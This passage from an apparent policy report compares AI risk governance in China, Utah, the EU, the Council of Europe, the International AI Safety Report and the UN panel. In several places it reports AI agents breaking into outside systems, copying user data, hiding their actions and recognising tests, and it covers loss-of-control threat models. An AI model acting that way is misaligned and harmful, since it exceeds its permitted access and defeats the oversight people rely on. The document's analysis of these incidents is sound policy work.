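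### China's long list and shorter test

China's official list of AI risks is much broader than the accord's. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national committee on cybersecurity standards published in 2024, separates risks within the technology, such as biased models, poisoned training data and backdoors, from risks in its use. The second group includes cyberattacks, crime, weapons, leaks of sensitive information, "cognitive warfare" and growing social discrimination. It also includes the risk that AI could one day copy itself, acquire resources and try to take control from humans.

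A version from September 2025 adds a third group for wider social effects, such as lost jobs, energy use and emotional dependence on humanlike chatbots. It proposes grading risks by where people use a system, how capable it is and how many people it reaches. AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers would each find most of their concerns in the document. But the framework is guidance, and it doesn't specify how much money or attention each risk should get.

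The binding rules are narrower. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, providers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites people to overthrow the state. Anyone offering the public a service that could influence opinion has to undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm. Inspectors can demand details of the training data, its labelling and the algorithm, and can have a service corrected or suspended.

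A 2024 technical standard for the assessment lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates socialist values. The others are discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of individual rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. Testers ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

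These thresholds give companies a clear target, which American companies don't yet have. They suit risks for which an occasional failure is tolerable. But a model could give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and still pass, and even one answer with working instructions for a nerve agent would be too many. Loss of control is in the framework but not among the 31 risks. The 2023 measures also don't cover models still in development that haven't been offered to the public, so if an unreleased model broke into a computer system, China's general cybersecurity laws would apply instead.

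Chinese officials say they want to balance development with security. Human rights groups see the content rules as an extension of censorship, and the order of the 31 risks supports that view. The rules on discrimination and privacy can still protect people, but the same office decides which answers are discriminatory and which are politically unacceptable, and Chinese citizens have few ways to challenge its decisions.

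### Utah's acne pilot

US state governments also have to act on incomplete evidence. They license doctors and regulate prescribing, and a 2024 law lets Utah relax its rules for a company while it tests an AI product. In October 2026, Utah let an AI from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review describes the arrangement in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions for the next 400 after they are issued, and then checks a sample every week.

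Medical researchers would usually want a randomized trial before the AI treats patients, while a company would usually prefer to start selling it. Utah compromises by limiting the possible harm and letting the AI treat more people as evidence comes in. Acne is a sensible place to try this because the wrong cream rarely leads to hospitalization.

The reviews are more likely to reveal common errors than rare ones, just as ten interviews are likely to uncover only common problems. The table assumes one prescription per patient and a reviewer who never misses an error.

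| Unsafe prescriptions | Chance of at least one in the first 100 | Chance of at least one in the first 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 39% |

Before any patient used the cream, the first stage would almost certainly expose an AI that is often wrong, but it would probably miss a rare error. Even 500 prescriptions without a mistake would be compatible with an error rate of about 0.6%, or 600 patients in every 100,000.

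Real reviewers also miss things. The radiologists did much worse when an AI gave them wrong answers, which suggests that a physician with 100 plausible prescriptions to approve may start to trust them too readily. A reviewer who sees only what the patient told the AI will also miss anything the patient left out. For example, some acne creams are unsuitable during pregnancy, but neither the AI nor the reviewer can act on a pregnancy the patient didn't mention. Reviewers who saw only the notes in the Nigerian trial may have had the same problem.

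If the reviewer checks only prescriptions, they won't see the patients whom the AI wrongly turns away. The pilot also has no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients' skin improves more than it would have under a doctor's care. Finding out would require following patients for months, ideally in a randomized trial.

The weekly samples are meant to catch later changes, such as an update that makes the AI worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a physician checks 20 prescriptions a week and the error rate rises from 1% to 5%. The chance of finding at least one error in a given week would rise from 18% to 64%. One bad prescription would therefore be weak evidence of a change, and the physician might need a month or more of results to be confident. The state could make the samples much more useful by deciding in advance how many errors would return the pilot to full approval.

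The design would be dangerous for a product whose rare mistakes kill people, and useless for the risk of a pandemic, since nobody could review the first 100 cases and then decide whether to continue. But for small, reversible harms, it produces evidence much sooner than a trial would, and other states could easily improve it.

### Security, commerce and votes

Cyberattacks and weapons appear on the American, British and Chinese lists. Both threaten the state, and governments already have intelligence services and military laboratories to deal with them. The director of national intelligence chairs Trump's task force. Officials can argue that only a government can assess such threats, because the evidence is often secret, whereas courts and ordinary regulators can handle a biased hiring tool. Silva and Oduro's complaint about company safety frameworks also applies here, because this reasoning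 makes harm to a minority seem a lesser kind of problem than harm to a nation.

Commercial interests affect both which risks governments choose and how firmly they act. At a meeting in India in February 2026, American officials promoted AI exports and rejected global governance in favour of national "sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Britain announced its institute's new name alongside a partnership with Anthropic, and presented both as good for growth. Ministers argue that a country without an AI industry will have little influence over how anyone builds the technology. This is a reasonable argument for wanting the industry, but a government that has promised growth from AI also has a reason to avoid examining the technology's faults too closely.

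Party politics matters most for risks that involve speech and identity. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's main guide to managing AI risk. Officials said they were protecting free speech and wanted AI to reflect the truth. Critics thought the administration was deleting well-documented harms because the other party cared about them. No new study of misinformation prompted the change, and a future administration could reverse it without new research.

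Voters' wishes only partly explain which AI risks governments act on. About as many Americans want the government to protect workers from AI as want it to keep AI under human control, yet the accord is about control. Most state attorneys general are elected, and they have concentrated on children and misled customers, whose stories voters easily understand. China's leaders don't face competitive elections, but the prominence of political content in their tests suggests they worry about public opinion too.

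Governments also use AI, so they have a conflict of interest when they rank the harm their own use causes. The White House accord covers what six companies do with their models, and Britain's institute focuses on criminals, hostile states and uncontrolled systems. Neither would have helped the Dutch families whose benefits the tax authorities stopped. After that scandal, Amnesty International proposed a public register of government algorithms, which would be more useful in such cases than another test of frontier models.

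## How European law defines and ranks AI risks

The European Union's AI Act will require public bodies to list in an EU database most of the high-risk AI systems they use, although the public will not see entries from police and border authorities. This is close to the public register that Amnesty International wanted after the Dutch benefits scandal. The Act also covers models that could help someone build a weapon. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, notes that the EU chose binding rules while regulators elsewhere were mostly issuing guidelines. In 2026, legislators postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, so most of its protection against another benefits scandal does not apply yet.

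### What the Act means by risk

*Article 3*, the definitions section of the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, treats risk as a combination of probability and severity, as engineers and insurers do, but the Act seldom requires anyone to calculate it. Legislators did most of the ranking in advance by listing uses of AI, so a company can't move its product to a lower level just by calculating that its risk is small.

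| Category | What puts AI in it | Example | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | A use on a list of nine | Emotion recognition at work | A ban, with narrow exceptions |
| High risk | The intended use, or a role in a regulated product | Software that filters job applications | Risk management, data checks, records and human oversight |
| Transparency | Contact with people, or synthetic content | Chatbots and deepfakes | People must learn that AI is involved |
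| Minimal risk | Everything else | Spam filters | No special duties |
| Systemic risk | A general-purpose model's capabilities and reach | The most advanced language models | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security |

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists the nine banned practices, which include social scoring, indiscriminately collecting face images from the internet to build recognition databases, and some predictions of who will commit a crime. *Risk levels*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, places the vast majority of AI uses at the other end of the scale, where they pose no particular risk. These include spam filters, product suggestions and computer games.

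Whether AI is high-risk depends on what it is used for. A small model that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but the world's most capable model isn't when used to write birthday poems. Its developer still has duties, because the same model could do great damage if other people used it. The Act calls this systemic risk and ties it to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The harm must also be able to spread widely, for example through the many products built on one model. When the Commission decides whether a model qualifies, it can consider the number of users as well as technical performance.

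Because the definition compares models, a model could in principle leave the category when other models improve, without becoming any safer. Such a comparison makes sense if the main worry is abilities nobody has seen before, but makes less sense if the worry is a known ability, such as helping with a bioweapon.

A provider, the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, can also influence whether its product counts as high-risk. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* explains that classification starts from the purpose the provider intends. A company that sells a chatbot for general conversation and never presents it as a source of medical advice will probably have to tell users that they are talking to AI. It won't have to meet the rules for medical products, even if thousands of people ask the chatbot about chest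 pain. But a disclaimer in the instructions isn't enough to avoid the medical rules, because advertisements and sales materials also count as evidence of the intended purpose.

### How three communities shaped the law

The Commission based the structure of its 2021 proposal on product safety law. Under that law, legislators set broad requirements, standards bodies work out the technical details, and manufacturers show that their products comply. For riskier products, an independent organisation called a notified body checks the evidence. The product can then carry the CE mark found on European toys and electrical goods.

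Human rights lawyers influenced what the Act protects. The Act covers harm to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, and its high-risk list includes AI used in policing, asylum decisions and public benefits. The European Parliament added a requirement that some users of high-risk AI, mainly public bodies, assess its effect on people's rights before using it.

The Commission's proposal did not define risk. Parliament's negotiating text, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, contained the definition that ended up in the Act. It also defined "significant risk", taking into account how long a harm lasts and whether it falls on a particular group. Legislators dropped this definition, but the final Act still uses the term.

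Worries about the most capable models came later. Member states agreed their position on 6 December 2022, according to European Sources Online. ChatGPT had been released six days earlier. Parliament's position of June 2023 added rules for "foundation models", its term for models trained on broad data at scale. France, Germany and Italy pushed for self-regulation that autumn, but the deal reached in December included a chapter on general-purpose AI. The chapter's requirements to test models adversarially and reduce systemic risks closely resemble what AI safety researchers had asked for.

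### The Code of Practice

The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but gives little detail on how. Independent experts wrote more specific guidance in a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025 after consultations with hundreds of companies, academics and campaigners. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted its safety chapter. Developers who follow that chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

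An early draft also listed large-scale discrimination. Under the final code, companies should consider whether their models pose other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but discrimination is not one of the four they must always assess. The Act's definition partly supports this choice, because a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and a crude model can discriminate too. But the definition also mentions fundamental rights and harm that spreads at scale. If thousands of employers used hiring software built on one biased model, an applicant could face the same bias at all of them. Leaving discrimination off the list matters more until the Act's rules for recruitment tools apply, which should eventually prevent some of this harm.

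Companies can use the code to help show that they comply with the law, but signing it does not prove compliance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that only formal European standards create a legal presumption of compliance, and that the Commission has not yet requested any for general-purpose models. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the code and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but the Act still binds both companies.

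### Classifying three systems

Suppose a company wants to sell a model that looks for cancer in breast X-rays. Its lawyers would need to answer three questions:

1. Is it an AI system? Yes, because it infers from an image whether cancer may be present.
2. Is it a regulated product, or a safety component of one? Yes, because software intended for diagnosis is a medical device.
3. Does product law require an outside body to assess it? Almost certainly, since European medical device law requires this for most software that informs a diagnosis.

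The tool is therefore high-risk. If the answer to the third question were no, it would not be high-risk by this route, because in the European Commission's interpretation the last two conditions must both be met. Medical device law requires clinical evidence, and the AI Act adds requirements such as those on training data and human oversight, but neither law automatically requires a randomized trial or proof that patients live longer.

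A recruitment filter is also high-risk, but for a different reason. The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, this covers targeted job advertisements, software that screens applications and tools that evaluate candidates. The European Commission's *Article 6* allows several exceptions for listed uses that pose no significant risk, for example when AI performs a narrow procedural task. Software that only converts CVs to a common format might qualify, but a filter that scores applicants would not, because it influences who gets an interview. It also profiles people by using personal data to evaluate them, and the exceptions never apply to profiling.

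According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, human involvement alone does not change a system's classification under the Commission's draft guidelines. That seems wise, because reviewers often defer to an AI.

For a large general-purpose model, the starting point is the amount of computation used in training. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities above 10²⁵ operations. Engineers often estimate training computation as

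operations ≈ 6 × parameters × pieces of text

where the parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. A hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion pieces of text, would need about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations and exceed the threshold. One with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion pieces would need 4.2 × 10²⁴ and stay below it.

The developer of the larger model must notify the Commission. The developer can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that the model's capabilities do not pose one, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also classify the smaller model as carrying systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are great enough. If another company builds a recruitment filter on the larger model, the filter is high-risk and the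 underlying model still carries systemic risk, so the two companies have different duties.

### What applies in December 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act. National Law Review reports that it took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for most high-risk systems. The table combines the amendments with the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

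| Rules | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Eight original bans | In force since February 2025 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025; enforcement began on 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency duties | In force since 2 August 2026; older generators of synthetic content had until 2 December to label their output |
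| High-risk uses, such as recruitment | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

The delay occurred mainly because companies lacked standards for how to comply. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards requested for high-risk AI, on quality management. The standards may be late partly because the subject is difficult. It is much harder for engineers to agree on how far a hiring tool's rejection rates may differ between ethnic groups than on how hot a kettle's handle may get.

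Existing products get further relief. If a company sells a recruitment filter before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same version without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it makes no significant change to the design. This saves companies from reworking old products, but it also gives them a reason to release products just before the deadline and then avoid significant design changes. A public authority that already uses a high-risk system may have until August 2030 to comply. A benefits agency could therefore use a model like the Dutch one for several more years before these requirements applied, although data protection and equality law already apply.

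The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Since August the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model, restrict or withdraw it, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Omnibus put the office in charge of many products that companies build on their own models, and of AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. For those products it can inspect companies' offices, copy records and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. National authorities still supervise most other AI, such as a hiring filter that a small firm builds on another company's model.

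European law also has a lower threshold for reporting incidents than California law. A serious incident can involve one death, serious damage to property, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Claude Opus 4.7's copying of a real company's user data might have met this definition if European data protection law applied. But the Act does not count a model as general-purpose while it is used for research before a company puts it on the market. A developer could argue that this exclusion covers an internal model like the one that entered an outside system in Anthropic's tests.

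### Rights and acceptable risk

Human rights lawyers object that a risk scale makes rights look like something to trade against benefits. A tax office can't justify discriminating against one family by saying that it treated 10,000 others fairly. Yet the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI to reduce risks only until what remains is "acceptable", and developers are the first to judge whether it is. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann explains the Act's controls through precaution and proportionality, the principle that a measure should go no further than its purpose requires.

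Defenders can reply that courts balance rights too. European law allows governments to restrict many rights when this is necessary and proportionate, and the Omnibus describes the new ban on sexual deepfakes as a justified limit on freedom of expression. The Act also leaves existing discrimination law in place. This is a good answer in principle, but a court hears both sides and publishes its reasons, while a company judges its own product without having to hear from the people it might harm.

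Testing for discrimination can also intrude on privacy, because it may require data on applicants' ethnicity or religion. The Omnibus lets more companies and public bodies use such data to find and correct bias, provided that other data would not be enough and that they delete the sensitive data afterwards. This permission does not oblige anyone to look for bias. It is compatible with Amnesty International's demand to keep ethnicity out of risk scores, because an auditor can compare results for different groups without giving that information to the model.

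### Evidence for the categories

Critics also say that the categories lack evidence, and the Act gives no estimate of how often each listed use causes harm or how severe that harm is. The standard for companies that want wider exceptions is stricter, because the Commission can add one only if it has "concrete and reliable evidence" that some listed systems pose no significant risk. The Act thus puts the burden of proof on those who want less regulation, much as Huw Price recommends for catastrophic risk. The Dutch scandal strongly supports this approach for public benefits, because the families could not have proved the harm in advance. It gives weaker support for every other use on the list, and the Commission should collect evidence on each of them once the rules apply.

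The computing threshold can miss capable models as training becomes more efficient. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, developers could match the abilities of a 10²⁵-operation model after two years with about a ninth of the computation, well below the threshold. The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary and also lets it classify models by their capabilities. Computation is still a useful first filter because developers can estimate it before training finishes, when nobody can yet test the final model.

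### Medical devices and small firms

Makers of medical AI complain that the Act duplicates rules they already follow, such as those on risk management and technical records. According to the Omnibus, the Act deals with problems particular to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour, and manufacturers can include the extra checks in their existing assessments. But legislators evidently thought some of the complaints were justified. They told the Commission to identify, by August 2027, requirements it can limit because product law already provides equal protection. They also moved machinery, but not medical devices, out of the Act's main high-risk regime, so machinery law will contain the AI requirements instead.

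Small firms have fewer lawyers to handle compliance. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act overregulates high-risk AI and calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real". Some of the changes are substantial, though. Small and medium-sized companies can use simplified documents, and many can run simpler quality management systems. The Omnibus also extends a lower limit on many fines to somewhat larger companies. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules falls from €15 million to €3 million.

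Small firms also depend on information from the developers whose models they use. Under the amended Act, a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing on what information and technical access it will provide, and authorities can fine it if it doesn't. This may help small firms more than a shorter form would. Exempting them from the substantive requirements would be harder to justify, because a firm with ten employees can build a filter that rejects 100,000 applicants.

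### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries that is separate from the EU, adopted a treaty on AI in May 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the first to sign it. The treaty starts from human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The AI Act protects these too, but the first purpose listed in its opening article, in the Emerging Technology Observatory's copy, is to improve the EU's internal market.

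The treaty requires countries that ratify it to assess AI's effects on rights and democracy, take stronger measures where harm is more likely or severe, and consider whether some uses need a ban. It has no fixed list of high-risk uses and no computing threshold, so countries can respond to a new danger without waiting for legislators to add it to a list, but two countries could treat the same product very differently. The treaty covers public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each country can either apply the treaty's duties directly or deal with the risks in another way. Countries report their progress to one another, and no international regulator can fine a company for breaking the treaty.

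The treaty also requires countries to give people whose rights AI has seriously affected enough information to challenge a decision, and an effective way to complain. The AI Act includes a right to complain and a right to an explanation of some decisions, but most of its detailed rules are about the product. Dutch parents whose letters went unanswered might have needed the treaty's guarantees more than a better model, but they would still have depended on the same government to put those guarantees into practice.

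## How international bodies try to report an agreed view

The Council of Europe's treaty gives countries duties, but it contains no estimate of how likely or severe any AI risk is. Two groups of experts try to give governments a shared account of the evidence. One writes the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of a 2023 summit in Britain, and the other is a scientific panel that the United Nations created in 2025. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel.

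### How experts write an international assessment

International assessments mostly summarise existing research. Their writers judge which studies to trust, draft a summary and revise it after reviewers comment. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has summarised climate science for governments since 1990. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025), both supporters and critics quickly called the UN's AI panel an "IPCC for AI".

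| | AI Safety Report | UN panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | The chair leads the writers; 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominate an adviser | The UN General Assembly appoints 40 members | Governments and other organisations nominate authors; a bureau that governments elect selects them |
| Subject | Emerging risks from general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI | Climate change, its effects and possible responses |
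| Pace | Yearly | Yearly, with briefs in between | Every six to seven years |
| Governments' power over the text | Their advisers comment, but the writers decide | None | They review drafts and approve the summary |

More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition of the report, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, who disagree about how AI will change the world, and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI reviewed a draft, as did about 30 civil society organisations, none of them a medical association. The British government commissioned the report (IISD, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*), and its AI Security Institute helps to run the secretariat. The United States, home to most of the leading developers,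 is not among the 29 countries that nominated an adviser.

Both groups use company documents and preprints as well as journal articles. Bengio and colleagues mark company sources with an asterisk, so readers can see how often the evidence about a model comes from the firm that sells it.

Neither group publishes how many members disagreed with each finding. Bengio has final responsibility for the Safety Report, and contributors need not agree with all of it. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its first report as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse on every point. Readers therefore can't tell whether two members or 18 had doubts about its warning of possible catastrophe. Judges who disagree with a ruling often publish their own opinions, and expert panels could let their members do the same for the most important findings. The Oxford Martin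 AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a milder version, with an advisory council that would review the UN panel's annual report and could add footnotes.

The two groups are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Besides Bengio, two members of the UN panel were senior advisers to the Safety Report, and the panel cites that report repeatedly.

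### What the Safety Report treats as established

Bengio and colleagues sort eight risks into three classes and distinguish what researchers have documented from what they still dispute.

| Class | Risks | Better supported | Still uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Scams and abusive images, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | Criminals use AI for fraud and blackmail; criminal and state-linked hackers use it in attacks | How common AI scams are; whether AI helps attackers or defenders more; how far practical obstacles still stop weapon makers |
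| Malfunctions | Unreliable answers, loss of control | Models invent facts and write faulty code; they increasingly recognise tests | Whether future systems could permanently escape control |
| Systemic risks | Lost jobs, weaker human autonomy | Total employment shows no effect yet, though demand for junior workers seems to have fallen in some occupations | Whether new jobs will replace lost ones |

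The labels don't always match those in other official documents. Job losses count as a systemic risk here, but EU law uses the term for large-scale harm from the most capable models.

The term "loss of control" causes more confusion. In the Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues use it for scenarios in which nobody controls an AI system and there is no clear way to regain control. In February 2026 they concluded that current systems could not yet cause this. In September the UN panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. People eventually stopped the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face that summer, so the incident falls outside the Safety Report's definition but might fall within the UN's. A minister who read both documents could think the danger had arrived between February and September, although part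 of the change was in the definition.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

Both groups warn of an "evidence dilemma". Bengio and colleagues explain that governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive data.

A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safeguard costs $2 billion a year and would prevent $10 billion of harm a year if a suspected risk is real. A study that will settle the matter takes two years. If the government can drop the safeguard as soon as the study finds no risk, acting now is worthwhile when the probability p that the risk is real satisfies

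p × 10 > 2, or p > 20%

The government should therefore act even if the risk probably isn't real. But if a useless safeguard would stay in force for another eight years because nobody could get it repealed, acting now would be worthwhile only if the probability that the risk is real were above about 56%. That threshold would fall again if waiting could allow irreversible damage.

The argument about acting early is therefore partly over how easily governments can correct bad laws, which no test of an AI model can settle. An expiry date in the law would help, because the safeguard would lapse unless legislators renewed it, and nobody would have to find the votes to repeal it.

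The UN panel puts more weight on the danger of acting too late. In the United Nations (2026) announcement of the panel's report, Secretary-General António Guterres said that "the cost of waiting is rising". That is a judgement about policy as well as science, because it assumes that early rules would do more good than harm.

### What a focus on general-purpose AI leaves out

The previous edition of the Safety Report also covered bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues dropped these subjects in 2026 to focus on risks from the most advanced models, where they thought careful analysis would be most useful. They expected other assessments, including the UN panel's, to cover AI's broader effects.

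This division of work is sensible, but a reader could easily mistake the eight risks for a list of AI's main dangers. A filter that rejects job applicants, software that misses breast cancer and the Dutch benefits model would be outside the report's scope, because each does one narrow task. Power centralization, one of the Delphi panel's five most severe risks, has no section of its own. The report therefore uses "AI safety" in the narrow sense that Harding and Kirk-Giannini criticised.

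The UN panel's main subject is also general-purpose AI, but it covers more issues, including discrimination, children's rights and the loss of trust in news. The panel can't assess autonomous weapons because the General Assembly excluded military AI from its mandate.

### The UN panel's first reports

Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the General Assembly approved the 40 members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. American diplomats had objected that the UN was exceeding its mandate. Most members are computer scientists, but the panel also includes a philosopher, a specialist in children's use of digital media, and the journalist Maria Ressa, who is the other co-chair. Members serve until February 2029 as individuals, not as government representatives.

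Oweke writes in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments from all regions wanted to protect the panel from technology companies. Yet four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms. Excluding them would have made the panel more independent but less familiar with how companies build their models.

The panel wrote its preliminary report in about three months and published it on 1 July 2026. It mainly warned that safeguards are not keeping pace with AI's abilities. It also described harm already happening, such as sexual deepfakes of children and deaths linked to chatbots that encouraged users' delusions or suicidal thoughts.

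Such a fast synthesis can draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't quite support. An American study found a relative fall in employment of about 15% among workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations, while a Danish study that included older workers found almost no effect. The panel treats this contrast as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be true, but the difference may instead come from the workers' ages.

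In September the panel published a brief on the OpenAI incident. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the panel's argument that three conditions had come together: a harmful goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel said the immediate lesson was that cybersecurity had been neglected, but was more worried that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control.

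In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the panel treated a company's failure as a technical mystery and neglected corporate liability. They also criticise the panel's choice of case and lack of openness. Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating such a panel, so this is not an objection to international assessment itself.

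Their criticism of the emphasis is fair, but the two explanations are compatible. A court could hold a company responsible for failing to contain its agents while researchers investigate why the agents tried to hide what they had done. The panel's July report had already said that liability rules need to take account of AI agents. The complaint about the choice of case is harder to answer, because a brief on a benefits agency that used a biased algorithm would have drawn governments' attention to a different risk.

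### Health guidance that starts from patients

The World Health Organization (WHO) considers AI from the point of view of patients and clinics. Its 2021 guidance sets out six principles, including respect for patients' autonomy, clear responsibility for mistakes and fair access. In 2024 the WHO added more than 40 recommendations on large multimodal models, which can process images and other material as well as text.

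The WHO warns that clinicians may overlook a model's errors because they trust it too much, and that poorer health systems may be unable to afford the best products. It wants governments to require independent audits after a model's release, with separate results for groups such as older or disabled people. Researchers discovered the failures of the Epic Sepsis Model through an outside check of this kind.

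The health system matters as much as the software, as an example from the UN panel's report shows. AI helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes. This saved thousands from preventable blindness because a care network made sure that patients got treatment. A clinic with the same software but no eye specialist to refer patients to could have found the disease without preventing any blindness.

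The WHO makes recommendations, while the two expert groups are supposed to avoid making them. But its guidance on AI rests more on expert judgement about ethics and law than on trials, and a regulator can't use its principles to decide how many wrong answers are acceptable. The guidance is also little help with extinction or loss of control. Ministries can ignore it, and the United States left the WHO in January 2026.

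### From safety to impact

Governments have also tried to agree on AI at a series of summits. The resulting declarations are not binding, but they show what governments are willing to sign.

| Summit | Stated subject | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Safety, especially of the most capable models | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration |
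| Paris, February 2025 | "Action", including inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries, but not the United States or the United Kingdom |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | "Impact", including access and development | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China |

The host of each AI summit largely chooses its subject. Britain wanted to lead on safety, France wanted investment and sustainable AI, and India wanted wider access to the technology. The change was partly in emphasis, because governments had already mentioned human rights, fairness and privacy in the Bletchley declaration.

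Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris declaration for different reasons. British officials said that the text was unclear about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Britain's objection was partly that the declaration did not cover a risk fully enough, so its refusal was not a rejection of AI safety. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned in his speech in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

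A one-hour session in New Delhi covered the Safety Report in 2026. According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), Bengio named AI agents that work for long periods with little oversight as an important new risk. The United States signed the summit's declaration, which relied on voluntary measures, even though its officials had rejected global governance at the same meeting. In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, Oweke doubts whether the summits and UN talks are yet forming a coherent system.

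### Why AI is harder to assess than the climate

The IPCC's great advantage is that governments help set its questions and approve its summaries, so they can't easily disown the findings. Their involvement slows the process, and Oweke reports that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

That schedule would be useless for AI. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. If the doubling time is d months, the length grows over m months by a factor of

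2^(m/d)

At the slower rate, it would grow more than threefold in a year and about 2,300-fold over a climate assessment cycle of six and a half years. The trend may not last, and it doesn't measure risk. But even yearly reports go out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues stopped collecting evidence in December 2025, so their report could not cover the break-ins of summer 2026.

The UN panel can respond faster with briefs than with its annual reports, but Oweke notes that the briefs receive less scientific scrutiny. The panel released the OpenAI brief as an "advance unedited version" while world leaders were gathering in New York. Briefs are useful if readers treat them as provisional, but a head of government may remember the headline and forget that the findings are provisional.

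Climate scientists also have better access to data. Public institutions run many of the weather stations and satellites, and outsiders can check the temperature record. The UN panel reports that AI companies largely design the safety tests of their own models, and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. Neither expert group can demand more or see the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment, so any view they agree on may reflect only what companies have disclosed.

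The climate panel also expresses uncertainty better. In its reports, "likely" means at least a 66% chance. The summaries of the AI reports use such words without defining them numerically. AI experts often couldn't honestly give a precise probability, but a range would show whether "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" means 1% or 30%.

A consensus report on AI is still useful to a ministry with no AI specialists because it can separate documented harms from predictions and identify questions that nobody can yet answer. The UN panel, for example, says it doesn't know how much AI increases the risk of a deliberately caused pandemic, or whether faster work on individual tasks will make whole economies more productive.

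### Whose risks are counted

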